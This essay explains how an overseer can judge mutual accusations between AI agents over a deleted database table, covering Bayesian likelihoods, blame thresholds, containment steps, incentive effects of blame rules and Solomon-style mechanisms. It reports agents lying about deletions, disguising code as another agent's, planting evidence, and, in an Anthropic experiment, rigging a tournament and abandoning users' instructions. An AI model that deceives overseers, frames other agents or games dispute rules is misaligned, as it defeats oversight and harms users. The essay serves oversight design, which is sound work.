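The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the overseer had begun with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the clean-up agent's innocence, the same evidence would give only 6 to 1, or 86%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* recommends repeating such calculations over a range of plausible figures. Most importantly, the case should still be strong under the figures most favourable to the accused.

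### If the billing agent planted the record

The 96% depends on the network record being genuine. Agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their code as another agent's, so an overseer should consider whether one agent could have faked the other's connection. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a guilty billing agent would have planted the record. If it did, the innocent clean-up agent would have nothing to mention, because it never made the connection.

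If the billing agent is guilty, the overseer could find both the record and the omission in two ways:

- The billing agent planted the record, and the clean-up agent truthfully left the connection out: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
- The billing agent planted nothing, and the clean-up agent made a real connection but forgot to mention it: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.03.

The total is 0.23. If the clean-up agent is guilty, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The likelihood ratio for the record and the omission together is therefore 0.45/0.23, or about 2, down from 12. With the witness report, the odds are 3.9 to 1, so the probability that the clean-up agent is guilty falls to about 80%.

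Correcting only the ratio for the record would give a probability that is far too high. The probability of finding a record if the billing agent is guilty is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so the ratio for the record falls from 3 to about 2. Multiplying it by the old ratios of 4 and 2 would give 94%. The 4 is wrong because it applies only if there was a real connection to leave out. When there is a record, an innocent clean-up agent leaves the connection out 52% of the time (0.23/0.44) and a guilty one 50% of the time, so the omission no longer counts against the clean-up agent.

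The two items have to be weighed together because one act by the billing agent could explain both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras aimed at the same spot. If one camera records a passer-by who resembles the defendant, the other probably will too, so treating the recordings as independent exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

The witness report could have the same weakness. Suppose the witness agent only read the network record, and would name the clean-up agent with probability 0.6 if someone had planted that record. If the billing agent is guilty, the probability of all three pieces of evidence is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.129, compared with 0.27 if the clean-up agent is guilty. The probability that the clean-up agent is guilty falls further, to 68%.

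Overlooking a possible explanation can do just as much damage. The overseer can convert the odds between two suspects into probabilities only if there is no other possible cause. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that a scheduled job on the clean-up agent's machine deleted the table without either agent knowing. If it did, there is a 90% chance that it would leave a network record and a 60% chance that the witness would name the clean-up agent, which could not have mentioned a job it didn't know about. The odds between the two agents stay at 3.9 to 1, but the clean-up agent's probability of guilt is now only 59%, with 26% for the job and 15% for the billing agent.

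### How sure the overseer has to be

Whether 80% or 96% is enough depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *m* be the harm from missing the liar, and *b* the harm from blaming an honest agent, such as the loss of its work. If the overseer blames nobody, it misses the liar, and the harm is *m*. If it blames the clean-up agent and is right, there is no harm. If it is wrong, the harm is *b* + *m*, because it has blamed an honest agent and still missed the liar.

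With *p* as the probability that the clean-up agent is guilty, blaming it is the cheaper choice if

(1 − *p*)(*b* + *m*) < *m*, which means *p* > *b*/(*b* + *m*).

If blaming the honest agent is nine times as bad as missing the liar, *b* is 9*m* and the threshold is 90%. At 96%, blaming the clean-up agent has an expected loss of 0.04 × 10*m* = 0.4*m*, which is less than the loss of *m* from blaming nobody. At 80%, the expected loss is 2*m*, so the overseer should not blame the clean-up agent.

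The verdict is sensitive to how likely a planted record is:

| Chance that a guilty billing agent would plant the record | Probability that the clean-up agent is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 63% |

The result drops below the threshold once this chance exceeds about 6.5%. So unless an overseer can show that planting a record would have been very difficult, they have no case for blame, however suspicious the clean-up agent's answers seem.

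*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for criminal trials. If a false conviction is *s* times as bad as a false acquittal, a judge should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds *s*/(*s* + 1). If *s* = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. That value of *s* recalls the old saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

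In Günther's account, *s* depends on how severe the undeserved punishment would be, and judges should ignore benefits such as deterring crime or keeping dangerous people off the streets. An overseer cares little about retribution and mostly about preventing further harm, so it needs another basis for setting *s*. But it still makes sense to require more certainty for harsher penalties, such as permanently removing an agent rather than adding a note to its file.

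The threshold applies to the whole accusation. The calculation assumed that whichever agent deleted the table also lied about it, but the culprit may have forgotten doing so. If the overseer is 96% sure that the clean-up agent deleted the table but only 90% sure that a culprit would still have remembered, the probability that the clean-up agent lied is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86%. The overseer could then hold it responsible for the deletion but not for lying.

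Before giving up on a verdict, the overseer should work out what another check would be worth. In the 80% case, there is an 18% chance that the network record was planted. Suppose the overseer can settle this by comparing the record with a log that neither agent could write to. If the record was planted, the billing agent is guilty. If it is genuine, the odds that the clean-up agent is guilty rise to 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Either result would justify a verdict, and the expected loss would fall from *m* to about 0.27*m*, so the check is worth doing if it costs less than 0.73*m*.

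### Containment and blame

An overseer who cannot yet blame anyone still has plenty to do. Most of the urgent actions don't depend on who is guilty.

| Action | What it achieves | Drawback | Proof of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the table from a backup | Repairs the damage | May overwrite evidence that nobody has copied | None |
| Suspend both agents' write access | Prevents either from doing more harm | Delays the honest agent's work | Little |
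| Re-run the task with other agents | Gets the work done and may show whether the fault returns | Costs time and computing power | None |
| Give no verdict | Avoids blaming the honest agent | Leaves the liar undetected | None |
| Retrain or remove one agent | Stops the liar, if the verdict is right | If it is wrong, loses the honest agent and keeps the liar | Much |

Containment needs little proof because it is cheap and easy to undo. Suppose the lying agent would have a 10% chance of causing another €100,000 loss if it kept write access during the inquiry. The expected loss is then €10,000. If suspending one agent's access for that time costs €1,000 in delayed work, suspension is worthwhile for any agent whose probability of guilt is above 10% (1,000/10,000).

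At even odds, both agents are far above that level. Both are still above it when the probability of guilt is 80% for the clean-up agent and 20% for the billing agent, so both should stay suspended. If the overseer had shown that the record was genuine, the billing agent's probability would be about 3%, and that agent could have its access back. The same evidence can therefore justify suspending both agents without blaming either. The overseer should tell anyone who reads the file that a suspension is not a finding of guilt, because a later judge may otherwise count it as evidence.

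Investigators can also re-run the task on a copy of the database, using other agents with the same instructions. If these agents delete the table too, the instructions or the software may be at fault. If they repeatedly leave it alone, there is more reason to suspect the original agents.

If both agents run the same model, that model has deleted a table and lied about it whichever agent was responsible, so its developer has good reason to investigate it without waiting for a verdict. Replacing the clean-up agent with another copy of the same model, given the same instructions, would achieve little. If the agents run different models, the developer needs to know which one lied before retraining either. Training a model on a wrong verdict would penalise it for a truthful denial and might make it more willing to accept false blame.

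Agents can sometimes settle a conflict themselves, but the overseer should not let them choose the method. In several episodes of Anthropic's experiment with competing programming tasks, agents running Claude Mythos 5 agreed to a tournament that compared the speed of their programs. The agent programming in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers then handed over the project and abandoned their users' instructions. Agents can end a conflict this way without anyone finding out who did what.

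### What agents learn from the rule

The rule an overseer uses to decide disputes may influence how agents behave in later ones. This can happen if agents read the rule in their instructions, if they keep notes on earlier verdicts, or if a developer uses the verdicts in training.

A penalty discourages an act only if the agent is more likely to receive it after committing the act than after behaving well. The table compares some simple rules on this basis, assuming that the guilty agent accuses first in 70% of disputes. That percentage and the figures in the last row are invented.

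| Rule | Guilty agent gets the blame | Honest agent gets the blame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the first accuser | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Punish both | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Believe the agent with the better history | Depends only on history | Depends only on history | 0 |
| Blame only above the 90% threshold | 40% | 3% | +37 points |

**Believing the first accuser** favours the guilty agent, which knows about the deletion as soon as it happens, while the honest agent has to discover that the table is gone before it can accuse anyone. The rule also encourages agents to accuse each other before they have evidence.

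**Punishing both agents** gives them a reason to avoid incidents that lead to disputes. But once a table is gone, the honest agent gains nothing by telling the truth and might do better by helping to hide the loss. The rule also lets an agent that expects to lose its job anyway get another punished by accusing it.

Removing both suspects works well in a version of the party game Mafia with one culprit and one detective (Brand, 2026, *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*). If two players claim to be the detective, the villagers remove one at random and, if the game goes on, remove the other in the next round. With at least five players, this always catches the culprit, so falsely claiming to be the detective is a losing strategy. With three or four players, the game may end before the second removal, and the culprit wins half the time.

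The villagers can do this because they can still win as a team after removing their own detective. Similarly, an overseer whose agents are easy to replace may swap both for agents running a different model. This is reasonable containment, as long as the overseer doesn't record both as liars.

A rule of believing the agent with the better history would let an agent with a good history delete tables without risk, while one with a bad history would get the blame whatever it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection by Dahlman, that court verdicts based on statistics alone give people no added reason to obey the law because they don't distinguish between those who obeyed it and those who didn't. A wrong verdict against an honest agent would also worsen its history and make it lose the next dispute too.

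An agent's history can still help set the starting odds. If the clean-up agent's past conduct makes it twice as likely as the billing agent to be guilty, the odds in the case of the possibly planted record double from 3.9:1 to 7.8:1, a probability of 89%. That is just below the threshold, so even this history would not justify blame. The overseer also has to check that the history belongs to the same agent. Anthropic points out that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will, and a fresh copy under a new name would start with a clean history.

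A reduced penalty for confessing could improve on all these rules. With the figures for the 90% threshold, a guilty agent that denies everything has a 40% chance of the full penalty, and an honest agent has a 3% chance. If confessing brings a fifth of the full penalty, the guilty agent does better to confess and the honest agent does better to deny. This assumes that agents compare expected penalties. If they don't, the reduced penalty might only produce more false confessions.

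### King Solomon's dilemma

An overseer might also try to make the liar reveal itself through its choices. In the best-known example, from the Bible, two women each claimed to be the mother of the same baby. King Solomon ordered his men to cut the baby in two. One woman begged him to give it to her rival, while the other told him to go ahead, and Solomon concluded that the first was the mother.

Solomon's trick worked because the false mother didn't see through it. If she had, she could have begged for the baby's life too. Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, looked for a procedure that works even when both claimants understand it. They treated the baby as a prize that should go, free of charge, to the claimant who values it most, as Bag and Sabourian (2004) explain in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*. Both claimants know how much the prize is worth to each of them,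 but the judge doesn't.

*Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) gives a simple procedure of this type for a case where Anne and Bess both claim a painting. Suppose the painting is worth 100 to its owner and 40 to the other woman.

1. The judge asks Anne whether the painting is hers. If she says no, Bess gets it for free.
2. If Anne says yes, the judge asks Bess. If Bess says no, Anne gets it for free.
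3. If both say yes, Bess gets the painting but has to pay 70, and Anne has to pay a fine of 1.

Bess will pay 70 only if the painting is worth 100 to her, so she claims it only if she is the owner. Anne can predict this. If Bess is the owner, a false claim would cost Anne 1 and gain her nothing, so she tells the truth. If Anne is the owner, she can safely claim the painting because Bess won't claim it. Either way, the owner gets the painting and nobody pays.

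In a mutual accusation, the prize could be write access to the database, and the procedure would work only if the honest agent valued that access more than the liar did. There is no good reason to expect this. A liar that wants to hide evidence or delete more tables may value access more than an honest agent that only wants to send invoices, in which case the procedure would reward the liar. It is also unclear what a payment would mean to an agent that owns nothing.

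Later procedures need less information. *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* (Perry and Reny) requires only that the claimant who values the prize most knows that it does. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) uses an auction with a small entry fee. A claimant who enters alone gets the prize for free. If both enter, both pay the fee, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. The claimant who values the prize less expects to lose the auction and forfeit the fee, so it stays out. Mihara also proves that the two claimants can't gain by bribing each other, as they could under an earlier procedure, which would matter if two agents could collude. But both of these later procedures still give the prize to whoever values it most.

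Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, question this assumption even for the two women, since the false mother may want the baby more. Their procedure relies on a different assumption, that the true mother would rather see the baby go to a third party than to the liar, while the liar doesn't care who gets it if she can't. Applied to the database, the procedure would work like this:

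1. The overseer picks one agent at random as the proposer. Both agents then name the honest agent, without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, the agent they named gets write access.
3. If they disagree, both pay a small fine, and the proposer may change its answer. If it now agrees with the other agent, that agent's answer decides and it gets its fine back. Otherwise, a new agent gets the access.

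Suppose the billing agent is honest and the proposer. If the clean-up agent names itself, the billing agent will refuse, because it would rather a new agent take over than the liar. The clean-up agent then loses access and pays the fine, so it does better by telling the truth at once.

Gans and Holden list three conditions for such disputes, and a mutual accusation between AI agents may violate all of them:

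- The rightful claimant must be one of the two. If a faulty script deleted the table, neither agent is guilty and both deserve access.
- Each claimant must know whether its own claim is true. An agent that has lost its memory of the deletion doesn't.
- The honest claimant and the liar must have different preferences about who else gets the prize. What an agent prefers depends on its training and instructions, and the overseer may not know.

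The procedure can also fail if an agent is malicious. If the clean-up agent would rather pay the fine than see the billing agent win, only a larger fine will stop it from lying.

Experiments with people are not encouraging either. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) tested a related procedure in which a buyer reported whether a product was of high or low quality and a seller could challenge the report. Buyers in theory had no reason to lie, but those with a high-quality product lied more than 30% of the time, largely because they feared that sellers would challenge even a true report. When buyers and sellers had slightly unreliable information, the rate of lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. An otherwise honest agent might also lie if it expects nobody to believe the truth.

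Agents trained by trial and error may have further trouble. Ponti (2000), in *Splitting the baby in two*, modelled claimants who gradually adopt whatever has worked better instead of reasoning through the whole procedure. All earlier proposed procedures failed under these conditions, though Ponti offers an alternative.

Stakes are more promising when somebody can later check who was right. Suppose two companies run the agents, and an outside inspector who reads both companies' logs would identify the guilty agent 80% of the time. The overseer asks both companies to agree that the loser will pay the winner €10,000. A company that knows its agent is innocent expects to gain €6,000 (0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 10,000), and one that knows its agent is guilty expects to lose the same amount. A refusal is then evidence of guilt, although a company may also refuse because it can't afford the risk or doesn't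 know what its agent did. Willingness to bet is informative only because the inspector can usually identify the guilty agent from the logs, so this method can't replace good records.

### Disputes with different partners

A single mutual accusation gives equal reason to suspect both agents, but a series of them may not. Suppose exactly one of the billing agent, the clean-up agent and the reporting agent is a habitual liar, and each is equally likely to be the liar. In any month, a pair that includes the liar has a 20% chance of accusing each other, while a pair of honest agents has a 2% chance of doing so by mistake.

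If the only dispute in a month is between the clean-up agent and the billing agent, each has a 48% chance of being the liar. Now suppose the clean-up agent also has a dispute with the reporting agent, while the billing agent and the reporting agent have no dispute with each other.

| Liar | Clean-up and billing agents have a dispute | Clean-up and reporting agents have a dispute | Billing and reporting agents have none | Product | Probability |
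|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.0392 | 86% |
| Billing agent | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.0032 | 7% |
| Reporting agent | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0032 | 7% |

The change of partner makes the difference, since another dispute with the billing agent would have left the odds between those two even.

Cryptographers use the same idea when several machines compute something together and some may be dishonest. In *Efficient Multi-party Computation with Dispute Control*, each fault leads to a dispute between two machines, at least one of which is dishonest. The system then prevents that pair from having another dispute. If at most *t* machines are dishonest, an honest machine can have disputes with at most *t* others, so a machine in dispute with *t* + 1 others must be dishonest. For example, if only one machine is dishonest, its second dispute identifies it. Each dishonest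 machine can therefore cause at most *t* + 1 disputes, and all of them together can cause at most *t*(*t* + 1).

An overseer can copy part of this method. After an unresolved dispute, the billing agent and the clean-up agent should no longer share a login or a table, and each should work with a different partner. If the liar causes trouble again, the overseer will learn more from a dispute with a new partner than from another between the same two agents.

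Accusations between AI agents provide less certainty, because two honest agents can accuse each other by mistake. An agent may also have more disputes because it has more work. The clean-up agent changes tables that everyone uses, so the overseer should compare its disputes with those of other agents doing similar work. Accusations from partners that run the same model should count for less.

The overseer should also record each dispute and its evidence, not just the verdict. Otherwise, if the first verdict wrongly blamed the clean-up agent, the next judge might treat that mistake as proof that the agent habitually lies.
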